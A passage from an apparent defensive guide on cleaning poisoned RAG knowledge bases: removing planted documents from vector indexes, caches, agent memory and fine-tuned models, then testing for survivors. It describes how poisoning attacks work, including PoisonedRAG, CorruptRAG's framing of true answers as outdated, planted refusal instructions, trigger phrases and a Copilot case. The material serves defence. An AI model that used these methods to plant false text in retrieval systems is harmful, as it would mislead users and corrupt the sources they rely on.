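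Even the file name wouldn't have shown how the planted text reached the disk, because the attacker had changed the file outside the program. The investigator has to look for that in the records of the computer or storage service that held the file.

### What signed ingestion adds

An operator can make the chain harder to forge by accepting only signed documents. The submitter's software computes a hash of each document and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The ingestion system checks the signature with the matching public key and stores the signature with the documents.

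In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested nine attacks on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, which received its knowledge base in signed bundles. Checking only the signature and hashes took about 4.5 milliseconds but let through six of the attacks, including an outdated bundle and one signed with a withdrawn key. Also checking the bundle's sequence number, expiry date, key and embedding model blocked all nine and took about as long.

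The first version of the stricter check accepted a signature from any trusted key, but checked only whether the key named in the bundle had been withdrawn. An attacker could therefore sign with a withdrawn key and name the current one. Before relying on a recorded key name, an investigator should confirm that the named key produced the signature.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis then signed a poisoned bundle with the publisher's valid key. It contained 150 false passages aimed at 30 questions that the model had previously answered correctly. The bundle passed both checks, as expected. The model now answered none of the 30 correctly. It gave the attacker's answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one.

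A signature shows which key was used to sign a text and that nobody has changed the text since. It doesn't show that the text is true or that the key's owner signed it. Patil points out that an insider with a valid key can sign a false document as easily as a true one, so checking signatures alone gives no protection against that insider.

Lists of approved documents can also let false claims through. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a filter that blocked every document whose hash was not on an approved list. The filter stopped all the poisoned chunks, but the false claims still got through in descriptions of people, things and relationships that the system had written from the same documents. It also couldn't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment to the regulations. Provenance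 records therefore have to cover text that software derives from a document, and somebody still has to check the content of new documents.

Signing documents still helps because it narrows an investigation. If the system requires signatures and a planted document has none, the attacker must have bypassed the normal process. If the signature is valid, the investigator can focus on who could use that key, including anyone who might have stolen it or broken into the publishing system.

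### Finding the route and naming the person

The operator can close an entry route without knowing who used it. Evidence for the route comes from the ingestion record, the source version, the request log and, for a direct write, the database log. The investigator can test a suspected route by sending a harmless document through it into a separate copy of the system. If the document gets in and leaves the same pattern of records as the planted one, the explanation is plausible. If it can't get in, either the explanation is wrong or somebody has already closed the route.

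Naming the person behind an account takes much more work than identifying the account. Investigators have to connect the account to a login session, the session to a device, and the device to whoever was using it at the time. They also have to rule out a stolen password, a shared account and malware. For an outside account, often only the forum, hosting company or email provider has the necessary records, and it may release them only to the police or under a court order.

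The person who added a planted document may be innocent. In one of Cai and colleagues' cases, an attacker compromised a website that a user of the chatbot Quivr trusted. The user added the site to a personal knowledge base and received manipulated answers days later. Every internal record would correctly show that the victim had submitted the page. The investigators had to connect two separate runs of the program, one that stored the page and one that retrieved it, to find that the malicious text had come in through the web crawler.

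Evidence of intent has to come from outside the document, perhaps from drafts on the person's computer, payments or messages. The trace records may also help, since an attacker may well test whether the planting worked. It is suspicious if someone used one account to ask the target question six times in the hour after the upload, before any customer had asked it, although a careful employee might also test a page after updating it.

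The incident report should state only what the records support. It can say "The account m.jones saved version 18 at 14:02 from a device it had not used before," because others can check that. It should not say "M. Jones planted the false refund page," because on this evidence that accusation may well be wrong.

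## How are planted documents removed from every place that holds a copy?

If the shop whose assistant sent customers to a fraudster's refund page deletes the bad chunk but leaves the planted wording on the staff wiki, the next nightly run will store the wording again. The new chunk may have a new identifier, in which case a quarantine that lists the old one won't cover it.

It is therefore safest to start at the source and work toward the copies:

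1. Close the entry route. The shop resets the password of the account that saved the page and cancels its access tokens, because otherwise the attacker can plant new text during the cleanup.
2. Fix or block the source. The shop restores the last good version of the wiki page, which also gives the assistant a correct text to retrieve. If the text came from somebody else's website, the crawler has to skip that address.
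3. Quarantine the documents. The first suspects have been in quarantine since containment, and the operator now adds everything that the wider search turned up.
4. Delete the chunks and their embeddings, once a copy of the evidence is safe outside the knowledge base.
5. Clear the *derived copies*, meaning anything made from the documents that can outlive them, such as summaries and cached answers.

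Derived copies are removed last because software may recreate them while the planted text is still retrievable. An emptied answer cache, for instance, stores the false answer again as soon as somebody asks the question. However, a derived copy that the search can return, such as a report that a colleague wrote from a false answer and saved in the knowledge base, needs to be quarantined at the same time as the planted document.

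The operator should also keep a list of every removed text, with its hash, source address and document identifier. The ingestion software should check new documents against this list, comparing word sequences as well as hashes so that lightly edited copies don't get through. The operator will need the list again whenever somebody restores a backup.

### What deletion does inside a vector index

Many vector databases use a type of index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). It is a network that links each entry to a limited number of others, mostly similar ones. A search starts at an entry point and follows links toward entries closer to the question.

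Deleting from such a network is harder than adding to it. *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that each entry stores only its outgoing links, so the index has no list of the entries that link to the one being deleted. Finding them all means scanning the whole network. Most systems avoid this by marking the entry as deleted and leaving it out of the results. According to *Curator* (2024), an HNSW index typically overwrites the old data only when a new entry reuses its slot.

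How long deleted data stays depends on the product. *Optimizer*, a page in the documentation for the vector database Qdrant, describes a cleanup that rebuilds a segment of the index once the share of deleted entries passes a threshold. The example settings are 20% and a minimum of 1,000 entries. If an operator deletes 500 planted chunks from a segment of 500,000, only 0.1% of the entries are deleted, so this cleanup may never start. The operator can lower the threshold or change the index configuration to trigger a different rebuild of the segment, since any rebuild purges the deleted entries.

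Weaviate, another vector database, calls its deletion marks tombstones and clears them periodically. Clearing may take longer as the index grows. The setting for how often this happens is in Weaviate's *Vector index*. Pinecone, a hosted service, cleans each part of the database every four hours, removing files that newer writes have replaced, and runs a wider pass every week.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 records into each of three systems, deleted 10%, and checked what remained on disk. ChromaDB no longer returned the deleted records, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings, practically unchanged, from its index file. The HNSW index they tested in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function, so an application has to hide the entries itself. Weaviate's files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after the deletion, though this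 may only mean that the periodic cleanup hadn't run yet.

They also turned embeddings back into text and recovered about a quarter of the names in deleted biographies of living people. This is a serious privacy problem for ordinary deletions, but a smaller one for planted text, since the attacker already knows what it says. The privacy risk is greater if the attacker altered a genuine document that contained customer data.

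An entry marked as deleted can still affect which other entries a search finds, because the search may pass through it. In a small index of 1,000 entries, Chakraborttii and colleagues compared marking 50 entries as deleted with removing them. They built the queries to land almost exactly on the deleted entries, and the results differed in 95% of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how often results would differ for ordinary questions.

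### How deletion can hide legitimate entries

Reusing a deleted entry's slot can also make a legitimate chunk unreachable by search, even though it is still in the database. This can happen when the only link to the legitimate chunk comes from a planted one. When a new entry takes over the planted chunk's slot, the software rearranges the links around it and may leave the legitimate chunk with no incoming links.

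Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, measured how often this happens. They deleted 5% of a standard dataset, put the same entries back, and repeated this about 3,000 times. By then, 3% to 4% of the entries were unreachable, and searches found about 3% fewer of the correct results. Making the search more thorough didn't help.

Those 3,000 rounds amount to replacing the whole dataset 150 times, so removing a few hundred planted chunks from a million should do very little damage on average. However, the chunks most at risk may be the legitimate ones that answer the target question, which users now need. Both kinds of chunk resemble the question, so they are likely to be neighbours in the network.

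To find unreachable entries, Xiao and colleagues request as many results as the index has entries and note which entries are missing. They put these in a small backup index and search both indexes for every question. After a one-off cleanup, rebuilding the index is usually simpler. *SHINE* (2025) describes rebuilding after a certain number of deletions as common practice.

Better repair methods exist, but an operator who buys a database usually can't choose which one it uses. Wu and colleagues compared several after deleting half the entries of another standard dataset. The share of entries that a search could reach fell from 99.2% to 91.7% with an existing method called Wolverine, but only to 97.9% with their own, which reconnects a deleted entry's neighbours to each other and invalidates leftover links to it.

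### Finding and clearing the derived copies

Deleting a planted document completely from the vector index leaves its other copies in place. For example, many systems also keep a separate keyword index for exact-word searches.

| Copy | How to find it | How to clear it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword index | Search for a distinctive phrase from the planted text | Delete the document there too and refresh the index |
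| Replicas (duplicate servers) | Send the same search to each one | Synchronise them, then search again |
| Backups and snapshots | List all those made since the first planting | Let them expire, and apply the removal list after any restoration |
| Cached answers | Look for the affected questions from the trace records | Empty the whole cache |
| Summaries | Follow the derivation records, or search for the false claim | Write them again from clean documents |
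| Knowledge graph | Find every description that used the planted document | Delete it, or rewrite it from its other sources |
| Agent memory | Search by source and by claim | Delete planted entries and have a person review mixed ones |
| Saved conversations | Use the reverse lookup in the trace records | Stop sending the false answer back to the model |
| Documents written from false answers | Search for the claim in documents newer than the first false answer | Correct the claim and keep the rest |

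A search that no longer returns a planted document doesn't prove that every server has removed it. Pinecone notes that caches, replicas and the routers that direct traffic don't all update at the same time. Backups are best left unedited, since a mistake could make them useless, but the removal list should be stored with them so that whoever restores one will see it.

Planted text is hard to remove from a knowledge graph because the software often combines several documents into one description. False claims survived in descriptions like these in the construction-regulation system. The operator can't simply cut the planted part out of a combined description, and should have the software rewrite it from the remaining sources.

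A language model can also keep a temporary internal cache of text it has processed, to avoid processing the same text twice. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) describes an attack in which this cache preserves the influence of text the system has already discarded. Operators who run their own models should therefore clear these caches.

### How long deleted text affected Copilot's answers

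In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested how long Microsoft 365 Copilot kept using a document after it was deleted. They placed a false sales report on a company's shared drive, deleted it, and kept asking Copilot the same question. Copilot went on using the report for about 42 seconds. When they removed the false text but kept the file, Copilot went on using the text for about 74 seconds. For genuine documents, the delays were about 164 and 183 seconds. They attribute the delays to Copilot's index, which Copilot refreshed only periodically. Until the index was refreshed, an answer could cite the deleted file with a broken link.

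These times are from 2024, and Microsoft may since have changed how often it refreshes the index. The 2025 fix to Copilot's audit log concerned the record of which files Copilot had read, not the refresh schedule. A company can measure the current delay by deleting a harmless test document and repeating a question that only this document answers.

A few minutes' delay is a minor problem as long as nobody declares the cleanup finished too early. RoyChowdhury and colleagues also describe a more lasting problem. If an honest coworker copies the false answer into a new document, Copilot can still retrieve it from there after the attacker deletes the original.

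### Cleaning an agent's memory

Some agents save notes from one conversation to use in later ones. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment instruction, valid until 30 June, planted in a supplier's PDF. The agent saves the payment details without the end date and in July sends a payment to the wrong account. Deleting the PDF from the knowledge base would not change the saved note.

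Chen and colleagues tested 310 such cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. They then asked each agent to clean its memory, using one neutral prompt that didn't identify the planted text. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the planted text in 86.3% of the cases where it had been saved, but they did so while keeping all the legitimate memories they were supposed to keep in only 56.1%. The results varied widely. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, 93% of repairs were fully successful in one agent program, OpenClaw, and 24% in another, Hermes. Asking an agent to clean its own memory is therefore risky unless that memory is backed up first.

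Cleanup is easier when the operator knows which entry is bad. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the planted entry from the store and running the search again restored clean behaviour in over 90% of the poisoned cases at three levels of difficulty.

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven procedures for cleaning a memory store that contained 30 planted entries. The score combines the share of planted entries removed ($ER$), the usefulness that the store retains ($UR$), and how well the poison stays away afterwards ($RR$):

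$$RC = \frac{2 \times ER \times UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$$

Doing nothing scores zero because $ER$ is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because $UR$ is zero. The best procedure deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. A set of detectors for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the planted entries were plausible false statements with nothing unusual in their wording. Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the software that scores well on it, so the exact scores deserve caution, but the result fits the earlier finding that a text's wording is a poor guide to whether it was planted.

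None of the non-destructive procedures removed planted instructions in an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source. Deleting the memory would also delete the true fact it contains, so a person has to separate the fact from the instructions.

Munirathinam also found that deletion can silently fail. When an entry is added to Cognee, one of five memory systems connected to the software, Cognee doesn't return the identifier needed to delete it. The connecting software generated its own identifiers, and deletions that used them removed nothing. An operator should search for each entry after deleting it, whatever the software reports.

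### Deleting in place, rebuilding or rolling back

An operator can get a clean index in three ways, and the choice depends mainly on how much of the existing database they still trust.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the planted chunks in place | Fast, and keeps all other content | Leaves anything the investigation missed |
| Rebuild the index from the source documents | Removes text and embeddings written directly to the database | Brings back any planted text still in the sources |
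| Restore an earlier snapshot | Removes everything added since that date | Discards legitimate changes too |

Deleting in place is normally enough for a few planted documents that came in through a known upload account. Rebuilding is better if the attacker could write directly to the database. The operator should then recompute every embedding, because copying the old ones could preserve an altered embedding. Embedding a million chunks at 500 a second would take about 33 minutes, so computing time is often less of an obstacle than finding all the source documents.

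A rebuild cleans only the new index. Chakraborttii and colleagues point out that anyone who copied the old index file beforehand can still read the deleted embeddings. They propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records. This protects an old backup only if it was encrypted with the same key. The encrypted entries also stay in the network as noise, and searches in the tests then found only 90.4% of the correct results. For planted text, a rebuild and a removal list are usually enough.

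Restoring a snapshot creates a lot of work, although it looks like the most thorough method. Suppose a company took in 12,000 documents over the past 30 days. Attackers planted 50 of these, and investigators have found 40 of them. Staff also deleted 600 old documents in that time. The company restores a snapshot from 30 days ago.

All 50 planted documents disappear, provided that the planting started after the snapshot. So do 11,950 legitimate ones, and the 600 deleted documents return, perhaps including some that the company had a legal duty to erase. To recover the legitimate documents, the company has to replay the 30 days of additions through its checks:

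- The removal list blocks the 40 known planted documents, which leaves 11,960 to check.
- Suppose the check misses 10% of planted documents and wrongly flags 3.3% of legitimate ones. It stops 9 of the 10 unknown planted documents and lets one back in.
- It also stops about 394 legitimate documents. At five minutes each, a person needs about 34 hours to read everything flagged.
- Staff have to repeat the 600 deletions, and any edits have to go back in the right order.

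The company could have found the same nine documents by running the same check on the 12,000 without restoring anything. The rollback helps only if the list of 12,000 is incomplete, for instance because an attacker wrote chunks to the database without leaving an ingestion record. If the company has the source documents, a rebuild also removes those chunks, without losing the 30 days. A snapshot is therefore most useful when the sources are missing or the attacker may have altered them too.

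### Building a second index and switching over

However the operator produces the clean index, building it beside the old one is safer than changing the index that users are searching. Users keep searching the old index, with the planted documents quarantined, while the operator builds the new one. New documents that pass the checks go into both, so the new index is up to date when it is ready.

Some databases do this on a small scale as routine maintenance. While Qdrant rebuilds a segment, searches can still read the old one, and changes go to a separate segment that takes priority over the old one. For a whole knowledge base, the operator can store the name of the current index in one setting that the application looks up. Once the new index has passed the checks for surviving variants and lost content, the operator can change that setting to move all searches to the new index at once.

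The operator should empty the answer cache immediately after the switch, since answers from the old index may have entered it until then. If someone later complains about an answer, the index version in its trace record shows whether the old or the new index produced it.

It makes sense to keep the old index for a while in case the new one is missing something important. The old index's quarantine must stay in place, or switching back would return the planted documents to users. Once the operator no longer needs the old index as a fallback, they can move it to the evidence store or delete it.

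### When planted text has also trained a model

Companies sometimes fine-tune a model on their own documents or past conversations. If these included planted text, the model may repeat the false claim even when the knowledge base is clean.

To check, the operator can repeat the test without retrieved text on both the current model and the version from before fine-tuning. If only the current model gives the false answer, the training data is the likely source. Deleting the text from the training data won't change a model that has already learned from it, so the operator has to go back to the earlier version and repeat the fine-tuning on clean data.

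The tracing methods for RAG don't help much here because there is no retrieved passage to examine. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, built a separate tool, CodeTracer, for models that complete computer code. It starts from one malicious completion:

1. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour in a structured record and extracts the malicious piece of code.
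2. An embedding search finds the most similar training files. It compares them function by function, because the harmful part may be a small fragment of a long file.
3. A language model reads each of these files and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues report high accuracy across ten attacks. Their default test hid 20 planted examples among 80,000 clean files, although one attack needed 140. The method relies on unsafe code having a recognisable function, so the results don't show how well it would trace a false statement about a refund policy.

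Retraining a model without a planted document requires the training data, which a company that rents its model doesn't have. If the provider trained the model on a poisoned public web page, the company can report the problem, change models, or add a correct document to the knowledge base and test whether the model follows it.

If the company fine-tuned the embedding model on planted text, the model may rank similar texts too high, including any planted later. Going back to an earlier model means recomputing every embedding, so the operator should decide whether to do that before building the new index.

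## How can a cleanup be checked for surviving variants and lost legitimate content?

Before moving users to the clean index, the operator has to check whether the false answer comes back and whether the cleanup damaged anything else. In the RAGOrigin paper, Zhang and colleagues deleted the texts each tracing method had flagged, then asked the target questions again.

After a cleanup with RAGForensics, attacks meant to produce a false answer still worked in at most 5% of cases on any of the five datasets, but attacks meant to cause a refusal still worked in 55% to 97%. After a cleanup with RAGOrigin, neither kind of attack worked in more than 1% of cases. An operator who used RAGForensics on a refusal attack and didn't retest the target questions would have declared the knowledge base clean while most of those questions still failed.

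### Why a few missed texts are enough

RAGForensics failed against texts planted to cause refusals, having missed more than half of them. Its results on false answers show that an attack can still work when only a few texts are missed. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 50 HotpotQA questions with five planted texts each. Against the version of PoisonedRAG tuned to the retriever, it missed 8 of the 250 texts (3.2%). With the flagged texts removed, the system still gave the false answer to 6 of the 50 questions (12%). When the planted texts were instructions, the method missed 3 texts and the attack still worked on 3 questions.

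A miss rate counted per text therefore makes a cleanup look better than it is. If tracing misses each planted text with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the attacker planted $m$ texts for a question, the chance that at least one survives is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

For $p$ = 3.2% and $m$ = 5, this is 15%, close to the 12% of questions that still failed. In a campaign against 100 questions, about 15 would still have at least one planted text after the cleanup. In a single-document attack, one missed text is enough for the attack to succeed. *ToxicRAG* leaves testing RAGForensics and RAGOrigin against such attacks to future work.

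### The test set

A useful test set contains four groups of questions.

| Group | Where the questions come from | What should happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original questions | Trace records of the incident and of every other confirmed target | A correct answer, with no planted text among the top 20 chunks |
| Paraphrases | Users' own wordings in the logs, plus new ones | The same |
| Related questions | Names, products and unusual phrases in the planted texts | A correct answer, with no unexpected refusal |
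| Ordinary questions | A random sample from the logs | The same answer as before the cleanup |

The retrieval ranking matters as well as the answer. If the system puts the top five documents in the prompt, a planted text ranked sixth has no effect today, but it may enter the prompt when someone edits a document ranked above it.

Testing requires both the exact wording of each question and paraphrases of it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had a model reword each question before the search. The basic PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 62% of the time with or without the rewording, but the success rate of AgentPoison, which depends on a trigger phrase in the question, fell from 99% to 48%. An operator who tested only paraphrases could easily miss a surviving text of that kind. It is also best to ask each question in a new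 conversation, because the attacks worked less well when the system rewrote questions using earlier turns.

The check includes related questions because some attacks cover a whole subject. In the benchmark, trigger-based attacks are meant to make the system refuse any question containing a certain phrase, such as "OpenAI". The reported question may be one of thousands that contain that phrase.

Ordinary questions are a poor way to find planted documents that survived a cleanup. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines a poisoning attack as one that activates only for questions in the attacker's chosen set, and attackers have good reason to keep it that narrow because side effects attract attention. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports an experiment that added 100 planted documents to a knowledge base and then asked 100 unrelated questions. The documents had only a limited effect on the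 answers, so a knowledge base could pass a test of ordinary questions with all 100 still in place.

Their purpose is to reveal lost content, which needs its own test because a filter can stop an attack and still leave the system less accurate. TrustRAG, a filter in the benchmark, clusters the retrieved texts, discards suspicious ones, and has the model combine the rest with its own knowledge. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rates of three refusal attacks from between 59% and 87% to at most 1%. But the system then answered only about 75% of those questions correctly, compared with 99% with no attack and no filter.

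To test for lost content with less compute, the operator can first run the ordinary questions through the old and new indexes and compare the retrieved chunks. If both indexes return the same five chunks in the same order, the prompt is the same and the cleanup cannot have changed the answer. The operator needs to replay only the questions whose chunks or chunk order changed. Replaying the old prompt twice for each of these questions also helps, because some answers will differ by chance.

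### What a clean result proves

Suppose the operator asks 300 questions and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If 300 tests produce no failures, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. That limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so 60 tests without a failure support a limit of about 5%, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

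This holds only if the tests are independent and representative of what users ask. Three hundred paraphrases of one question mostly retrieve the same few chunks, so they are closer to one test than to 300. Replaying the same prompt ten times shows only how reliably that prompt works.

Even a properly drawn sample of questions can't reveal triggers it doesn't contain. Suppose a planted document survives that affects one question in 10,000. A random sample of 300 would miss every affected question about 97% of the time, and the cleanup would pass with the document still there. The operator would need about 30,000 random questions for a 95% chance of including an affected one. Questions taken from the planted texts are a much better use of the effort.

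If one of the 300 questions fails, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1.6%. Accepting that result would be a mistake, because the failure may come from a planted text that the investigation missed, and the operator can use the failed question to trace it.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

If a tracing method examines 15 legitimate texts for each incident and wrongly flags 2% of them, it produces an average of 0.3 false flags per incident. A person can then check everything it flags in a few minutes.

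The losses grow when the operator traces every question that the planted texts affected. At the same rate, tracing 300 questions would wrongly flag about 90 texts, or fewer if some texts are flagged for more than one question. The losses are also unlikely to be random, because RAGOrigin gives high scores to texts that closely match the question. The legitimate text at greatest risk may therefore be the one that answers the question best.

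Even with a 1% false positive rate, scanning a knowledge base that has a million legitimate chunks would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. One person reading those at five minutes each would need about 21 working weeks. The scan can help reviewers decide what to read first, but it shouldn't delete anything.

RAGOrigin's published rates don't apply to a scan of this kind, because Zhang and colleagues measured them on the few dozen texts nearest to a poisoned question. Multiplying those rates by a million would not give a reliable estimate.

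### Source, document, chunk or words

Operators can also lose legitimate content by deleting too large a unit.

| What the operator deletes | What it loses | What it may leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole source | Every legitimate document from that source | Copies on other sites or in other collections |
| The document | Any legitimate parts of the document | The same claim in other documents |
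| The chunk | The rest of the chunk, and context for its neighbours | Planted text elsewhere in the document, or the same sentence in an overlapping chunk |
| Only the planted words | Very little, if the cut is accurate | Other sentences by the attacker, or one part of a combined attack |

If the attacker wrote the whole document, it has no legitimate content to save. Deleting the whole source makes sense when the attacker controls it, as with a website set up for the attack, but not when it is a company wiki with one bad page.

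The hard case is a genuine document that the attacker altered. *Needle-in-RAG* argues for cutting only the responsible words, because deleting a whole chunk can remove a lot of legitimate knowledge. On Natural Questions, when RAGForensics or RAGOrigin flagged whole chunks, 93% to 98% of the flagged characters lay outside the planted claim. *Needle-in-RAG*'s word-level search did far better on this measure. But in a PoisonedRAG text, the attacker also wrote the words outside the claim, so deleting them loses no legitimate content.

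Cutting words can also leave part of an attack in place. Zhang and colleagues' RAGOrigin paper gives an example with two planted texts. One lists Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive for 2024 and Sam Altman for 2026, and adds that the current year is 2024. The other is an instruction to answer only for 2026. When only the list is in the prompt, the model answers correctly. If the operator removes the instruction but keeps the list, every test will pass, and the attacker can restore the attack by planting one sentence.

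It is usually best to restore an altered document to its last version from before the attacker's edit. This removes everything the attacker added, including parts that tracing missed, and brings back anything the attacker deleted. If no earlier version exists, someone who knows the subject should read the whole document, correct it by hand, and re-embed it.

### Returning documents from quarantine

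Someone needs to decide whether to restore each quarantined document, because legitimate content left in quarantine is effectively deleted. Before restoring a document, the operator should confirm its origin, have somebody check its content, and rerun the test set on a separate copy of the system that includes it. Adding all the candidates to this copy together is safest, because an attack split between two documents looks harmless when each is tested alone.

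The source of a quarantined document may also have changed during the quarantine. If a price list was quarantined for three weeks, the operator should run the usual checks on the current list and add that instead of restoring the old copy.

The reviewer should know the subject. A security engineer can see that an account logged in from a new device, but may not know whether a tax deduction is $15,000 or $65,000. A tax adviser would probably notice the wrong figure at once. To check whether reviewers reject too much, the operator can mix in documents known to be legitimate. If a reviewer rejects 4 of 20 such documents, the operator should recheck that reviewer's other rejections.

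Rare documents need protection because they can look like planted ones. *RAG Security and Privacy* mentions a defence that checks how many sample questions retrieve each document and removes documents with "narrow support". Often only a few questions retrieve a planted document, but the same is true of the manual for a discontinued pump or a leaflet on a rare disease. Methods that look for agreement between documents have a similar weakness because they can flag a legitimate dissenting medical opinion. Deleting a rare or dissenting document should also require some evidence about where it came from.

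To check whether a deletion would lose information, a reviewer can write a question that the document answers, remove the document from the test copy, and ask the question. If no other document answers it, a second person should approve the deletion. Reviewers can also compare deletion rates across languages, departments and authors. If 2% of the documents are in Welsh but 15% of the deleted ones are, the cleanup may have flagged text because it was unfamiliar.

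The attacker may also have deleted legitimate documents. Zhang and colleagues simulated an insider who removed every text containing the correct answer, and RAGOrigin still missed at most 2% of the planted texts. But removing planted texts doesn't restore the deleted documents, so the operator should review all deletions since the first text was planted.

### Adding correct documents

Stopping a false answer doesn't always restore the correct one. In the RAGForensics paper, deleting the traced texts reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to between 0% and 12%, but the system then answered only 40% to 84% of the questions correctly. Some of these questions may have been difficult from the start, since Zhang and colleagues selected questions on which the attacks had worked.

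They propose a repair step in which a person or a capable model supplies the correct answer and a language model turns it into a text of at most 30 words. The operator adds a marker that labels this text as the latest information, and changes the system's instructions so that the model prioritizes marked text over everything else. The knowledge base stores the user's question as a stand-in for the marked text. When a search finds the question, the software puts the marked text into the prompt. With the planted texts deleted and this step added, no attack succeeded and the system answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly.

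This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model was instructed to treat a text containing the answer as true. In effect, the operator has pinned an answer to a question. That may be a good idea for a refund address or the dose of a medicine, but somebody has to keep the answer up to date, or the model will keep using it after it becomes wrong. The ingestion software must also strip the marker from incoming documents, so that an attacker who learns the marker can't use it to pin a false answer.

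Correct texts also help without special instructions. In the 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues left the planted texts in place and added 5 or 30 correct ones for each target question. The table shows how often three of the attacks succeeded on Natural Questions.

| Attack | No texts added | 5 added | 30 added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instruction to refuse | 85% | 3% | 2% |
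| CorruptRAG, reworded by a model | 88% | 50% | 20% |

Refusal attacks, which RAGForensics traced poorly, almost disappeared with five added texts. CorruptRAG was the most resistant attack, and on MS-MARCO it still succeeded 44% of the time with 30 texts added. Its planted text presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current, so more texts with the correct answer don't directly contradict it.

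Retrieving more chunks is a poor substitute. In the RAGForensics paper, the PoisonedRAG attack still succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions when the model received 50 texts instead of 5. This is probably because only one of the top five texts supported the correct answer for most of the benchmark's Natural Questions queries, so a longer list mainly added irrelevant text.

The benchmark probably overstates how much ordinary documents would help. A language model wrote the added texts, and the researchers put the target question in front of each one, which is also how PoisonedRAG gets its texts to rank high. A normal help page would often rank lower. Thirty texts with the same answer would also fill the top five and push out any legitimate document with a different view. For a known target question, it seems reasonable to add only one or two well-sourced documents and check that they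 reach the top five. This can't protect questions that nobody knows are targets.

### Watching for re-planting

The attacker may try again with a new account and new wording. The list of removed texts will stop copies and light edits, but a fresh paraphrase can get past it. The new text still has to rank high for the target question, which the operator now knows.

The ingestion software can therefore keep the embeddings of all known target questions and compare every new chunk with them. If a chunk would enter the top 20 for any of these questions, the software holds it until a person has read it. With 200 target questions and 5,000 new chunks a day, this takes a million comparisons a day, which an ordinary computer can easily handle. The software will also hold legitimate news about the same subjects, so somebody has to review the queue promptly.

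A chunk written directly to the database bypasses this check. To catch it, the operator can run the target questions against the live index every night and report any chunk in the top 20 results that wasn't there the night before. The operator should also rerun the full test set after changing the language model, embedding model or chunk size, because a surviving text that had no effect under the old settings may work under the new ones.

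The attacker may also choose different questions. A sudden rise in refusals on one subject is worth investigating, as are new documents from any source or account that the investigation linked to the campaign. If a document added after the cleanup describes a corrected answer as out of date, as a CorruptRAG text would, the operator should confirm the change with whoever is responsible for that information before making the document searchable.
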